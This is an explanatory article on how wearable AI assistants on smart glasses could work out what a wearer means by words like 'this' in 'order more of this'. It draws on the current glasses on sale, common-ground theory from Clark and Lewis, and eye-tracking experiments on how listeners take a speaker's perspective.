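# How AI Assistants Infer What a User Means from What Both Can See

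## What does a request such as "order more of this" leave unsaid?

A wearable AI assistant is a program that people use through a device worn on the body, most often a pair of glasses with a camera, microphones and small speakers. The wearer makes a request aloud, and the assistant answers in speech or carries out a task through a phone or an online service. Because the camera points roughly where the wearer's head points, the wearer can use words such as "this", "that" and "here", much as they would with someone standing next to them. The meaning of these words, which linguists call deictic expressions, depends on the situation in which somebody says them. Inferring what a wearer wants from such words is a problem for computer vision, linguistics and the psychology of conversation, and engineers have worked on versions of it since at least 1980.

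A wearer might say "order more of this" while standing at a kitchen counter that holds a nearly empty bottle of olive oil, a bottle of vinegar and a bottle of soy sauce.

The request "order more of this" doesn't specify who should act on it, though another adult in the room would probably know what to do. The wearer may be talking to the glasses, to a partner who does the shopping, or to someone on the phone. Many devices handle this with a wake word, a fixed phrase that starts the assistant, or a tap on the frame. That works for an opening request, but less well half a minute into a conversation, when the wearer has just asked the assistant how long olive oil keeps and then turns to the partner.

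If the wearer is speaking to the assistant, the wearer's intent has four parts: the referent, the act requested, the goal behind it, and the limits the wearer takes for granted.

The referent of an expression is the particular object, place or event it picks out, and "this" could refer to any of three bottles. Identifying the right bottle is not enough, because nobody can order more of one particular bottle. The wearer is using the bottle to refer to a kind of product, which linguists call deferred reference. The same bottle is olive oil, extra virgin olive oil, one producer's extra virgin olive oil, and the 750 ml size of that oil, and pointing at it more carefully would not show which of these kinds the wearer means.

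"Order" may mean paying for a bottle of oil now, putting one in the basket for Friday's delivery, or adding it to a list. "More" suggests an earlier purchase, which the assistant may or may not have a record of. The request also leaves out the goal. The wearer may simply want never to run out, or may need oil for dinner tonight, in which case even the right oil would be useless if it arrived in two days.

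The request also leaves out limits, such as the same brand or something close to it, about the usual price, one bottle rather than a case of twelve, and delivery to the house soon enough. These are awkward because the wearer often has not thought about them. Someone who would be annoyed to receive a $60 bottle does not think "under $60" before speaking.

A guess about one part also changes which guesses about the others are likely. If the goal is to restock, the nearly empty bottle is the obvious referent, wherever the wearer was looking. If the wearer has just tasted the soy sauce and praised it, "this" probably means the soy sauce, even if the bottle is full.

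"Order more of this" might mean "buy one more 750 ml bottle of this brand of olive oil from the shop I used last time, at about the price I paid then, and get it here by Saturday." People don't spell all that out to someone who can see the bottle. They leave out what they consider common ground, which is what each party knows or assumes and has reason to think the other does too. A wearer who says "order more of this" is treating the assistant as though it shared that common ground.

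### An early answer: "Put-That-There"

In 1980 Richard Bolt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a system that could handle two deictic expressions in one short command. The user sat facing a wall-sized projection of simple coloured shapes, wearing a magnetic wrist sensor that measured the arm's position and direction. A speech recogniser with a small vocabulary picked up the commands. When the user said "put that there", the program selected the shape the user was pointing at on the word "that" and moved it to the spot the user was pointing at on the word "there".

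Neither word described anything. The program used the user's arm to identify what each word referred to, and the speech to determine when to read the arm. Designers of assistants still rely on that combination, but Bolt's program had an advantage over an assistant in a kitchen. It had drawn every shape on the wall itself, so it had an exact list of the candidates and their positions. The user could also do only a few things to a shape, and could easily fix a wrong guess by moving the shape back. An assistant in a kitchen has to build its list of candidates from a recording.

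### What the glasses record

Recording from the wearer's own position goes by the name of egocentric sensing. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, treat the recording as a bundle of six streams:

o = {I, A, U, P, G, D}

Here I is the first-person video, and A is speech and background sound. U stands for motion and location, and P for cues about space and interaction, including gaze, hands, objects and body pose. G covers explicit inputs, and D is the state of the device, including its permissions and privacy settings. All the streams except D cover a period leading up to the present. That history matters for the kitchen request because the event that explains "this" may have happened several seconds earlier, when the wearer tipped the oil bottle and little came out.

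The same authors then write the whole system as a function. With the time indices left out, it is:

(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q; B)

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the inputs are the recent recording o, the system's current context and memory s, and the user's intent q, all under a budget B for such things as weight, power, heat and network access. The outputs are feedback to the wearer y, an updated memory s′ and, optionally, an action α, such as a call to a shopping service. The formula allows q to be "explicit or inferred", but treats it as an input in both cases. With "order more of this", q is missing, and the assistant has to work it out from o and s before it can choose α sensibly.

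How much of q could come from the video? Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* that continuous imaging lets assistants observe what users see. This is true of the room's contents but much less true of the wearer's attention, because people see sharply across only about two degrees, while a camera records its whole field with fairly even sharpness. At a distance of 60 cm, two degrees covers a patch about two centimetres wide, smaller than the label on a bottle. TechCabal's *Every product announced at Meta Connect 2025* gives a field of view of 122 degrees for the camera on the Oakley Meta Vanguard, a pair of sports glasses. If that is the horizontal angle, the camera covers a little over two metres of wall at the same distance. The image therefore includes all three bottles, along with the toaster and yesterday's post, and nothing in it shows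 which of them the wearer had in mind.

The centre of the camera image is a poor substitute for where the wearer is looking, because eyes can move while the head stays still. The lens may also sit near one end of the glasses, several centimetres from the nose. If it points straight ahead, the centre of the image falls the same distance to one side of whatever the wearer is facing. That is most of the width of an oil bottle, and people keep their bottles close together, so the centre may fall on the wrong one.

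Head movement also blurs the picture, and kitchens are dim in the evening. Motion sensors help to stabilise the image, and Yuan and colleagues report that recent cameras do better in low light and high contrast. But no camera improvement will recover what the wearer learned by hand. Olive oil, for example, often comes in dark glass. The wearer knows from the weight that the bottle is nearly empty, while the video may show only a green bottle and not how much oil is left.

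The other difference is delay. To save power, some glasses keep the main processor asleep while a small chip listens for the wake word and monitors the motion sensors. The largest models still do not fit on the device, so the glasses send harder reasoning to remote computers, which adds more delay. If the camera starts only at the wake word, it misses the bottle being tipped. If the frame arrives a second late, the wearer's hand may have moved on to the vinegar. Zhang and colleagues warn that evidence can go stale in this way and that the resulting errors can pass into memory or action, and an unauthorised purchase is harder to put right than a wrong answer.

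### Finding the bottle and being understood

The program that interprets the recording is usually a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text, and sometimes sound, and answers in text. In a common design, one part cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, in the same format the model uses for pieces of words. A language model then processes the patches and words together and produces its answer piece by piece. Given a frame from the kitchen and the words "order more of this", the model might produce a name ("olive oil"), the coordinates of a rectangle around a bottle, or an instruction to a shopping program.

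Producing the rectangle is a form of localisation, which means finding where an object is in an image or video. Computer-vision papers often call this "visual grounding", which can be confusing because psychologists use "grounding" for the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other. If the assistant asks "the olive oil?" and the wearer answers "yes", they have done some grounding in the psychologists' sense. It helps to use "localisation" for finding the object and "grounding" for establishing understanding, since an assistant can do either without the other. It can draw a perfect rectangle around the oil bottle without giving the wearer any sign that it has done so. It can also suggest olive oil based on last month's shopping order, and get a "yes", without having located any bottle in the image.

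Good localisation also solves only part of the wearer's problem. In a typical localisation task, the model is given a description, such as "the green bottle on the left", and has to find the matching object. "This" doesn't describe the object, so a model that can find olive oil in any kitchen still has to work out that the wearer means the olive oil.

### Glasses on sale in late 2026

Worldwide shipments of smart glasses without displays rose by 210% from 2023 to 2024, according to figures from the analysts Counterpoint Research cited in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026). Shipments were 110% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, and 139% higher in the second half.

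Google announced its plans for the glasses in December 2025. The first pair would have no screen, and wearers would use the camera and microphone to ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about their surroundings (Fortune, 2025). Pre-orders opened on 12 November 2026. Samsung engineered the glasses, and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed the frames (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). Prices start at $395, and general sale begins on 10 December, with the United States and South Korea first (Mehta, 2026, *You can finally pre-order Samsung's smart glasses with Android XR*). The glasses have a 12-megapixel camera at eye level, microphones, buttons and a touch-sensitive surface on the temples, and the wearer's phone does most of the processing (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung Intelligent Eyewear*). Shaik also lists ordering a cab or food as a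 use, so a request like the one in the kitchen is close to what Google is selling the glasses for.

Google sold smart glasses years before Meta, with Google Glass in the 2010s, but Meta entered the current generation of AI glasses first, with Ray-Ban Meta in 2023, and has the wider range. In June 2026, Meta (2026) announced Meta Glasses, a line under its own name that starts at $299 and whose assistant, Meta AI, runs on a model called Muse Spark. The same version of the assistant is available on Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses in the United States and Canada. In September, Meta released audio-only glasses and a third generation of Ray-Ban Meta that is slimmer and has longer battery life, as Schoon (2026) reported in *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*. Wearers of the pairs without a camera, which Android Central's *Meta now has over 100 different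 AI glasses styles* covers, would have to name the oil. The main subject of that month's launch event was Muse, a separate product, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta outlines Muse, AI glasses and VR device updates at Connect 2026*. Muse is a personal agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user.

The Meta Ray-Ban Display, from 2025, adds a small colour screen in front of the right eye. Road to VR's *Meta Unveils Ray-Ban Smart Glasses with Display, Launching for $800 This Month* gives its launch price as $799. The screen helps with grounding because the assistant could show the wearer the product it is about to order. Without a screen, the assistant has to describe the product aloud or send the wearer to the phone.

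Yuan and colleagues tabulate the hardware of twelve products released between September 2023 and June 2026. Set against the kitchen, the available signals look like this:

| Signal | What it could add in the kitchen | Availability on glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The counter, the bottles, hands in front of the wearer | Eight of the twelve products have 12 megapixels; some glasses outside the table have no camera |
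| Microphones | The request and other voices in the room | All twelve, with three to six microphones each |
| Motion sensing | Turns and nods of the head | Eleven of the twelve list motion stabilisation |
| Spatial sensing | How far away each bottle stands | Three of the twelve list it |
| Eye tracking | Which bottle the wearer's eyes rest on | Mainly developer and research devices, in the grouping of Zhang and colleagues |

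Most smart glasses do not track the wearer's eyes. The table of Yuan and colleagues has no column for eye tracking, and Shaik does not list it for the Google glasses. The best-known glasses that have it belong to Project Aria, which Meta built for research. Gao and colleagues count eye trackers among the components that now fit into eyewear, so size alone does not explain the omission. Every added sensor also draws power from a very small battery (the first Ray-Ban Meta held 160 milliampere-hours, a few per cent of a phone's), makes the device more complex and raises further privacy concerns. For most wearers, the assistant must therefore choose among the three bottles using the spoken words, a wide picture of the counter and some record of head movement, with no measurement of where the wearer was looking.

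## When does something both parties can see count as common ground?

Two people can both see something, and one can even know that the other has seen it, without being able to refer to it safely. So even if the camera has recorded the oil bottle and the wearer is looking straight at it, the bottle is not necessarily common ground, and "this" may not be a safe way to refer to it.

*Reference Diaries* (Clark and Marshall, 1978) shows that two people seeing the same thing isn't enough to make it common ground. In its example, a cinema is running several Marx Brothers films a night. Ann and Bob both go to *Monkey Business*, and neither knows that the other is there. The next morning Ann asks Bob, "What did you think of the movie?" Bob saw the film she has in mind, but he can't tell that she means that one. In another version, Ann notices Bob in the audience, but he doesn't notice her. She knows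 that he saw the film, but he doesn't know that she knows, so if he also went to two other films he may pick the wrong one. In a third version, Bob does see Ann, but he moves to another part of the theatre before she can wave. She thinks he doesn't realise that she saw him, so she still can't be sure he will know which film she means.

Each time Clark and Marshall add a condition ("Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows", and so on), they can write a more complicated story that meets the condition and still leaves Bob unsure. Because this never ends, Ann would apparently have to check an infinite list of conditions before saying "the movie", yet people say such things in a second or two. Clark and Marshall called this the mutual knowledge paradox.

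### The conch shell

The philosopher David Lewis had already published a finite definition in 1969. Clark (1996) adopts it in *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, and explains it with an example set at the beach. Clark is examining a rare conch shell when his son walks up, and they look at it together. Each is vaguely aware of the whole scene, including the shell, himself and the other person looking.

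Take a proposition p, a community C of two or more people, and a situation or event b. Then p is common ground in C if and only if:

1. each member of C has the information that b holds;
2. b indicates to each member that all of them have this information;
3. b indicates to each member that p.

Clark calls b the shared basis. On the beach, b is the scene and p is that there is a conch shell between father and son. Both are aware of the scene (condition 1), and each can tell from it that the other is aware of it too (condition 2) and that there is a shell there (condition 3). Clark keeps "has the information" loose on purpose, so that it covers knowing, believing, assuming and seeing. Replacing it with one of these gives mutual knowledge, mutual belief and so on.

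Ann and Bob do not meet condition 2. Both were at *Monkey Business*, but nothing about the evening indicated to both of them that the other was there.

How can three conditions replace an infinite list? Clark and Marshall answer with an example from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, in which Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each looks at the candle and at the other. Ann sees the candle. She also sees that Bob is looking at it while she is, and she assumes that he is paying attention and that he would draw the same conclusions from the scene as she would. So she concludes that Bob knows there is a candle. Bob's reasoning mirrors hers, so he must have reached the matching conclusion about her, and she can conclude that Bob knows that she knows. She could carry on for as long as she liked, but she has no need to, because the same piece of evidence supports every step.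 Clark and Marshall write this as an equation:

Co-presence + Assumptions = Mutual knowledge

In the candle case, Ann assumes simultaneity, attention and rationality. When the evidence is weaker, she must assume more. For example, if the candle was on the table yesterday, she must also assume that Bob remembers it.

### Two other definitions

Theorists have also defined common ground without mentioning a basis. Write E(p) for "everyone in C has the information that p". The two alternatives are then:

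- iterated: E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))), and so on without end
- reflexive: i = E(p and i)

The reflexive version refers to itself, since i is one of the things that everyone has information about.

Clark rejects the iterated version as a description of what people have in their heads. Nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs, and most people can't follow even the fourth line. Stopping at that line doesn't help much. In the encyclopedia entry *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) counts 30 separate statements in the first four lines for two people, 120 for three and more than 11,000 for ten. Clark also argues that a lie should need a more complicated representation than an honest belief, but in the iterated version it doesn't. For example, a father who lures his son to a surprise party with a story about the neighbours' new dog has to keep track of both what the son thinks they both believe and the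 fact that there is no dog.

Many theorists still regard the iterated version as the only proper one. The disagreement is partly about what a definition is for. Lewis derived the endless series from his three conditions, but called it "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". A logician can use the chain to work out what follows from common ground, while a psychologist needs a definition that describes something people can hold in mind.

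The reflexive version does fit, but it saves less work than its length suggests. Clark and Marshall (1981) point out in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* that to check whether i is true, Ann has to check that she and Bob both know i, which means checking i again. The reflexive version also leaves out people's reasons for their beliefs. In Clark's example, a father and son each believe that the father will be home at six, and each believes that the other believes it. The father believes it because of a note he left, which the son never read, and the son because of a note he left, which the father never got. Their beliefs match by luck, and neither is justified in holding them.

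Clark concludes from this that, in practice, people take something to be common ground only when they think they have a proper shared basis for it. He calls this the principle of justification. If an assistant suggests olive oil because of last month's order, and the wearer says "yes" thinking it saw the empty bottle, the two agree by luck in the same way. When the wearer finishes the vinegar the next week and says the same words, the assistant suggests olive oil again, although the wearer now means vinegar.

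### Seeing the same thing together

Shared bases also differ in what Clark calls quality of evidence. Looking at the shell together is excellent evidence that father and son both know it is there, but poor evidence that they both know it is six years old. Common ground therefore comes in degrees. In the kitchen, looking at a bottle together may make it common ground that the bottle contains oil, but not that it is nearly empty.

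The father and son on the beach have perceptual co-presence, which means that the two people and the object are openly present together. Clark takes this notion from his 1981 work with Marshall. He calls the part of the world that a person can perceive at a given moment that person's perceptual shell. When two people stand side by side, their shells overlap, but perceptual co-presence also requires them to attend to the same thing and be confident that they have done so.

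Something both people can see usually becomes common ground through an event that stands out to both. One person may point at a chair and say "that chair". Or one may notice what the other is doing, as when a visitor to a gallery sees a friend looking at a painting and says, "That is by Picasso." A scream from the next room becomes common ground without anyone pointing or looking.

People can also see the same object but describe it differently. If the father thinks they are looking at a snail shell and the son thinks it is a conch, they share the object but not an understanding of what it is. The same thing happens with a grocery order when one party sees an item as "the oil" and the other sees it as "the expensive Greek oil."

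### Which flower?

Three bottles could all meet the definition of common ground at once. Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick (1983), in *Common ground and the understanding of demonstrative reference*, tested what listeners do in that case, using passers-by as participants. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, describe two of the experiments.

In one study, a student named Sam approached people on the Stanford University campus, handed them a photograph of four types of flower in a garden, and asked, "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" The question could have referred to any of the four. Some people got a photograph in which one flower stood out slightly, and 55% of them described that flower without asking which one Sam meant. The others asked. When no flower stood out, only 15% described one without asking.

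The other experiment used a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then president of the United States, standing beside his budget director, David Stockman, with both men equally prominent. When Sam asked, "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80% answered "Reagan" and nobody answered "Stockman". When Sam asked, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", 20% answered "Stockman" and nobody answered "Reagan". Everyone else asked for clarification. Afterwards, all the participants could identify both men, and all rated Reagan as more familiar.

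The photograph was the same both times, so what stood out in it can't explain the switch. Sam's first question presupposed that the man was familiar, and the second that he wasn't. Clark and colleagues concluded that listeners choose the object that is most salient against the common ground as a whole, which includes what the speaker has just taken for granted. The word "more" may have a similar effect in the kitchen. If the wearer has bought the oil many times, and a neighbour left the soy sauce last night, "order more of this" favours the oil even if the soy sauce is in the middle of the picture.

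This may not show that listeners use common ground rather than whatever they happen to know. To show that, according to *Unconfounding Common Ground*, an experimenter must keep the information fixed and vary only whether it is common ground. Psychologists still disagree about how often listeners consider more than their own perspective. It is less open to dispute that many people wanted to check, even though there was no penalty for a wrong guess: 45% did when one flower stood out, and 80% did after Sam's second question about the two men.

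### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue that speaker and listener establish a reference together. Older theories left out the listener's part and treated the reference as complete once the speaker produced a phrase that fit only one object. In the collaborative account, the speaker presents a phrase, and the listener accepts it, either openly ("right", a nod) or by letting the conversation move on. If the listener can't accept it, and perhaps asks "which one?", one of them repairs, expands or replaces it until both are satisfied. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe the two as adding the understanding to their shared knowledge only once both have accepted the phrase.

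Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observed this in the laboratory. Two students sat with a screen between them, each with the same 12 cards of abstract figures made from geometric pieces. One student, the director, had to talk the other, the matcher, through putting the cards in a particular order. Eight pairs each did this six times, with a new order each time.

Once a director and matcher had agreed on a description, they could reuse it with little effort. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of turns they took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as someone skating with both arms stretched out in front, and later called it "the ice skater". The simplest exchange, in which the director presents a phrase and the matcher accepts it, made up 18% of the placements in the first round and 84% in the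 last.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this with the principle of least collaborative effort: the two parties try to minimise their combined work, from the first attempt at a phrase until both accept it. Under an older principle, the speaker alone looks for the shortest phrase that picks out one object. By that standard, "this" is a poor choice in front of three bottles. But a speaker may be in a hurry or may not know what the listener needs, and it often takes less work overall to say something vague and let the listener work out what is meant. A wearer who says "order more of this" may be doing so, assuming the assistant will ask if it needs to.

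Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define the grounding criterion as both parties believing that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. They also argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding and don't just wait for signs of trouble. The most common forms are acknowledgements such as "uh huh", continued attention, and a next turn that makes sense. If the wearer asks how long "this" keeps and the assistant starts talking about vinegar, the wearer hears the mistake at once. But after an order, the assistant may say only "done", which would sound the same whichever bottle it had picked, so the wearer may not notice a mistake until the parcel arrives.

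### Talking through a pair of glasses

How people ground what they say also depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may have, which they call constraints on grounding. Their own comparison covers such media as conversation, the telephone and letters. Here is how glasses without a screen would fit in:

| Constraint | Face to face | Telephone | Wearer and assistant |
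|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: both share the same surroundings | Yes | No | One-sided: the camera records the room, but the wearer has nobody there to watch |
| Visibility: each can see the other | Yes | No | No: the camera points away from the wearer's face |
| Audibility: they communicate by speaking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cotemporality: each message arrives about when it is produced | Yes | Yes | Roughly, with delays for processing |
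| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | Yes | Yes | Only if the assistant can listen and respond while the wearer is talking |
| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Reviewability: the receiver can go back over a message | No | No | For the assistant, if it keeps the recording; for the wearer, only with a transcript |
| Revisability: the sender can change a message before sending it | No | No | For the assistant only |

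The most serious problem is in the visibility row. In the candle example, Ann's evidence about Bob came from watching him look. Here, the wearer and the assistant can both see the counter, but the wearer can't watch the assistant look at anything, and a camera on the wearer's head can't record the wearer's face.

When a medium lacks one of these features, people switch to techniques that take less effort in that medium. A person who isn't sure which object a speaker means can point at one. In the flower experiment, one passer-by pointed and asked, "You mean this one?", then described the colour after hearing "yes". An assistant without a screen can only describe the object, which is quick when the options are three different products ("the olive oil?") and slower when they are two bottles of olive oil from the same producer.

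Delay also causes problems. Clark and Brennan note that people in conversation read meaning into even a brief gap and may think the other person has dropped out. A wearer who hears nothing for two seconds can't tell whether the assistant is processing the picture, didn't catch the request or is waiting for more. Many will repeat themselves, perhaps while looking at a different bottle.

### The three conditions in the kitchen

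A head-mounted camera makes it possible to meet all three of Lewis's conditions. Suppose the wearer, who knows the camera is on, lifts the oil bottle in front of it and says "order more of this". The shared basis b is the lifting of the bottle. The wearer has the information that it is happening, and so does the assistant, if it has processed the video. The lifting also indicates to the assistant that the wearer is aware of the bottle, since people rarely hold one up without noticing. It indicates to the wearer that the assistant has the bottle on record, since the wearer has put it where the camera points. Finally, both can tell from it that this is a bottle of oil. Lifting the bottle gives the assistant much of the evidence that it would otherwise need an eye tracker to get.

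Suppose a second bottle of the same oil, a full one, stands half hidden behind the toaster. The camera records it and the assistant recognises the label, but the wearer hasn't noticed it. Condition 1 fails because the wearer doesn't have the information, so the bottle isn't common ground and the wearer can't have meant it by "this". The bottle is still relevant to what the wearer wants, since someone with a full bottle in the house may not need another. The assistant could say, "There's a full one behind the toaster." If the wearer hears and understands, the bottle becomes common ground through talk.

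The assistant may not be able to tell whether the wearer has noticed the second, full bottle, because the frame looks the same either way. A program that treats everything in the frame as shared will assume the wearer knows about that bottle, and may then take "order more" to mean that the wearer wants a third.

A different problem arises when the wearer sees something without knowing that the assistant can see it too. Say the glasses keep the last 30 seconds of video in memory, but the wearer thinks recording starts with the wake word. The wearer shakes the last drops out of the oil bottle and puts it in the cupboard, then turns to the vinegar and the soy sauce and says the wake word, followed by "order more of this". Both parties have the information that the oil ran out, so condition 1 holds for that event. Condition 2 fails because nothing has indicated to the wearer that the assistant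 recorded it. The wearer is in Bob's position in the version of the cinema story where Ann spots him but he doesn't spot her.

An assistant that uses all the information it has will probably take "this" to mean the oil, because it has seen the empty bottle. But a wearer who thinks the recording has only just started is unlikely to use "this" for a bottle in the cupboard. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, describe a similar case in which Anne mentions to Pierre a man he met the day before. Pierre may have met many people, but he can rule out most of them because he knows Anne hasn't heard about them. The assistant should also rule out the oil when it works out what "this" refers to. The older video may still show what the wearer needs, and the assistant could ask about the oil separately, though a wearer who thought the camera was off might find the question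 unwelcome.

The wearer can also wrongly assume that the assistant has seen something, such as a bottle held up while the camera is off or a sleeve is covering the lens. Clark's 1996 chapter allows for such mistakes. Only an all-knowing observer could say what is really common ground between two people, and the people themselves act on their own beliefs about it. The father on the beach, for example, may talk about "the snail shell" until his son asks, "What snail shell?" As well as listing the objects in view, an assistant therefore needs to estimate which of them the wearer has noticed and what the wearer thinks the camera has recorded.

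### Can an assistant be a party to common ground?

So far the assistant has stood in for the second person on the beach. Whether it can really be one is open to doubt.

The definition's conditions concern only what information each party has and what the basis indicates to them, and they don't mention consciousness. On a loose reading of "has the information", a program meets all three conditions if it detects the bottle and stores the facts that the wearer is aware of the bottle and expects it to be on the recording.

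Clark's own account is stricter because it treats common ground as a form of self-awareness. The father is aware of a scene that includes his own awareness of it, and he takes his son to be aware in the same way. A program can store the fact that its camera was on at 18:42, but it is less clear that this counts as self-awareness.

The candle example also depends on an assumption of rationality, since Ann relied on Bob to draw the same conclusions she would. People generally assume that others have the same senses and notice the same things. This assumption fails with an assistant, which may read small print that the wearer never looked at. The assistant will also miss the smell of rancid oil, from which any person standing at the counter would know that the wearer is in no mood to order more.

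In a 2025 entry, Clark argues that people know artificial agents aren't real agents but pretend they are real agents of a nonstandard kind, and try to build whatever common ground fits the pretence. That common ground is limited because a chatbot has no childhood, home town or profession. A nuclear physicist talking to one therefore has to wonder whether it is all right to mention leptons.

The point about biography applies less to glasses that someone has worn every day for a year. The assistant may have a record of the last six orders and of every meal in between, which is more than most friends have. But that record doesn't show which events were shared. Clark's 1996 chapter compares the memory people need to keep track of shared events to a diary, in which an entry can serve as a shared basis only if it represents the diarist, the other person and the thing they experienced together.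 Stored video of a kitchen records the thing, but not whether the wearer noticed it or knew that the camera was on. Researchers have begun to test whether models can keep such distinctions.

A philosopher's post, *3. Demonstration and Communication* (2019), starts from a more modest requirement, that two parties communicating about an object both can perceive must at least know which object it is. They know this by knowing where the object is in a space they share. When they use words, the knowledge has to be common to both. An assistant that can locate the bottle therefore meets only part of the requirement, because the wearer doesn't know which object it takes "this" to mean until it describes the object or acts on it.

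If Clark is right about the pretence, a wearer can say "this" and get the right oil whether or not the assistant genuinely shares common ground with them. The risk is that the wearer will expect the assistant to have noticed everything a person would have. For example, a wearer who tastes the soy sauce and grimaces may expect the assistant to remember this, as a partner across the counter would, even though the camera was facing away from the wearer and didn't capture the grimace.

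## How well do people use a shared view to understand each other?

If an assistant has recorded a full bottle behind the toaster that the wearer hasn't noticed, the assistant should not take the wearer's "this" to mean that bottle. Psychologists have tested how well people handle a similar situation, in which they can see an object that they know the speaker can't see.

In 1981, Herbert Clark and Thomas Carlson argued that listeners should ideally search only common ground, since speakers can't expect to be understood on any other basis. Boaz Keysar and colleagues at the University of Chicago argue that listeners actually consider whatever fits the words from their own viewpoint, then use common ground to correct the result. They call this self-centred shortcut an egocentric heuristic, a term unrelated to egocentric cameras. In 1998 they reported that distracted listeners tended to disregard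 common ground, and in 2000 they published the experiment that started the main dispute.

### A candle the speaker can't see

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) seated a listener and a "director" on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots. The director, a research assistant who secretly followed a script, told the listener how to rearrange the objects in the slots. A few slots had closed backs, so only the listener could see into them. In one arrangement the listener saw three candles, but the smallest was in a closed slot, so the director saw only the two larger ones. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of those two.

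Twenty listeners wore eye trackers, because people usually look at an object just before they reach for it. For comparison, the closed slot sometimes held a toy monkey, which nobody could mistake for a candle. Every listener had played the director for one practice round, so they had seen the grid from the other side.

Listeners reached for the hidden object in 23% of the trials in which it fitted the director's words, and never when it didn't. They stopped themselves before moving it in 6% of trials and moved it in the other 17%. When they chose correctly, they took a median of about 2.8 seconds to settle on the right object if the hidden one also fitted the director's words, compared with about 2.1 seconds if it didn't.

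The first listeners may have lost track of which slots were closed, so in a second experiment 40 new listeners put the objects into the closed slots themselves, and those slots stayed in the same places throughout. They still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials, and the median delay was again 0.7 seconds. During the five seconds before the instruction, these listeners looked more at the shared objects than at the hidden ones, as if preparing to choose among the things the director could see, but the director's words still drew their eyes to the hidden object.

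Dale Barr, one of Keysar's co-authors, describes later versions of the experiment in *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking*. In one, listeners put the hidden object inside a bag, so they could no longer see it either, and the error rate stayed at around 20%. In a computerised version that gave listeners no feedback, the rate rose to between 40% and 50%.

Keysar and colleagues think the shortcut is usually worth using because it takes little effort, speakers tend to choose words that suit their listeners, and the speaker can often correct a mistake. In their experiment, however, the director's script called for the one phrase that would mislead the listener. The 20% error rate therefore comes from situations designed to cause errors, and everyday conversation probably produces far fewer.

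### Early signs of the speaker's perspective

Critics pointed out that the hidden candle matched "the small candle" better than the intended one did, because it was the smallest of the three. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, removed that advantage by using identical objects. For example, a listener who could see two red triangles might be told to put a blue circle above "the red triangle". When the speaker knew about both triangles, listeners were equally likely to look at either. When only the listener knew about one of them, listeners favoured the shared triangle from the earliest moments. The hidden triangle still interfered, because listeners looked at it more than at an unrelated hidden object.

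Hanna and colleagues also tested listeners who knew that the speaker had been misinformed about the objects. The listeners used the speaker's mistaken view to work out what the speaker meant. This skill is useful in a kitchen, where a wearer may say "the empty one" about a bottle that still has some oil in it.

But an instruction that could refer to either of two red triangles is odd, which might prompt listeners to think about the speaker's perspective when they normally wouldn't. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, avoided this with instructions that fitted only one object, such as "pick up the big duck". The display held a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. People tend to call something "big" when there is a smaller one to contrast it with, so a listener who hears "big" can expect either the big duck or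 the big box. If the small box is hidden from the speaker, though, the speaker sees only one box and has little reason to call it big. A listener who takes this into account can pick out the big duck before hearing the word "duck".

The 16 listeners were already looking more at the duck before the noun could have had any effect, which is hard to explain if people begin from their own view alone. But objects the speaker couldn't see still affected where they looked. Once they had identified the duck, they looked at the hidden small box more often than at a hidden bar of soap.

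Listeners would do poorly if they ignored hidden objects altogether. Sarah Brown-Schmidt, Christine Gunlogson and Michael Tanenhaus have pointed out that requests usually concern things both people know about, while questions often ask for something only the listener knows. For example, a wearer who asks "is there any more of this?" needs to hear about the bottle they haven't noticed behind the toaster. Brown-Schmidt has also argued that listeners treat common ground as a matter of degree, giving more weight to information when they have better evidence that their partner has taken it in.

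### What each side can still claim

The early Keysar experiments compared how listeners responded to a hidden candle and to a hidden monkey. The results show that listeners consider objects the speaker can't see, which is enough to reject Clark and Carlson's ideal as a description of what listeners do. To show that listeners ignore the speaker's view at first, the experimenters would also have needed to compare the hidden candle with an equally tempting candle that both people could see. Keysar and colleagues acknowledged in 2000 that their results fit both a theory in which common ground plays no part in the first search and one in which it makes hidden objects less likely candidates without ruling them out.

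Hanna and colleagues did include the missing comparison, and their result appears to support the view that common ground has a partial effect from the start. But Barr argues that listeners, who know which slots are closed before anyone speaks, may already be looking at the shared objects when the instruction begins. They would then look more at the shared triangle even if knowing the speaker's view did not affect how they process the words "red triangle". Barr interprets several studies as showing that listeners anticipate a shared object, then respond to the sound of the word without regard to common ground, and sometimes correct themselves afterwards.

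This objection is weaker against the duck experiment. Heller and colleagues checked where people were looking just before the word "big" could affect their gaze and found no difference between the conditions. But they had only 16 participants, and they measured the effect of an adjective, which may not behave like a noun.

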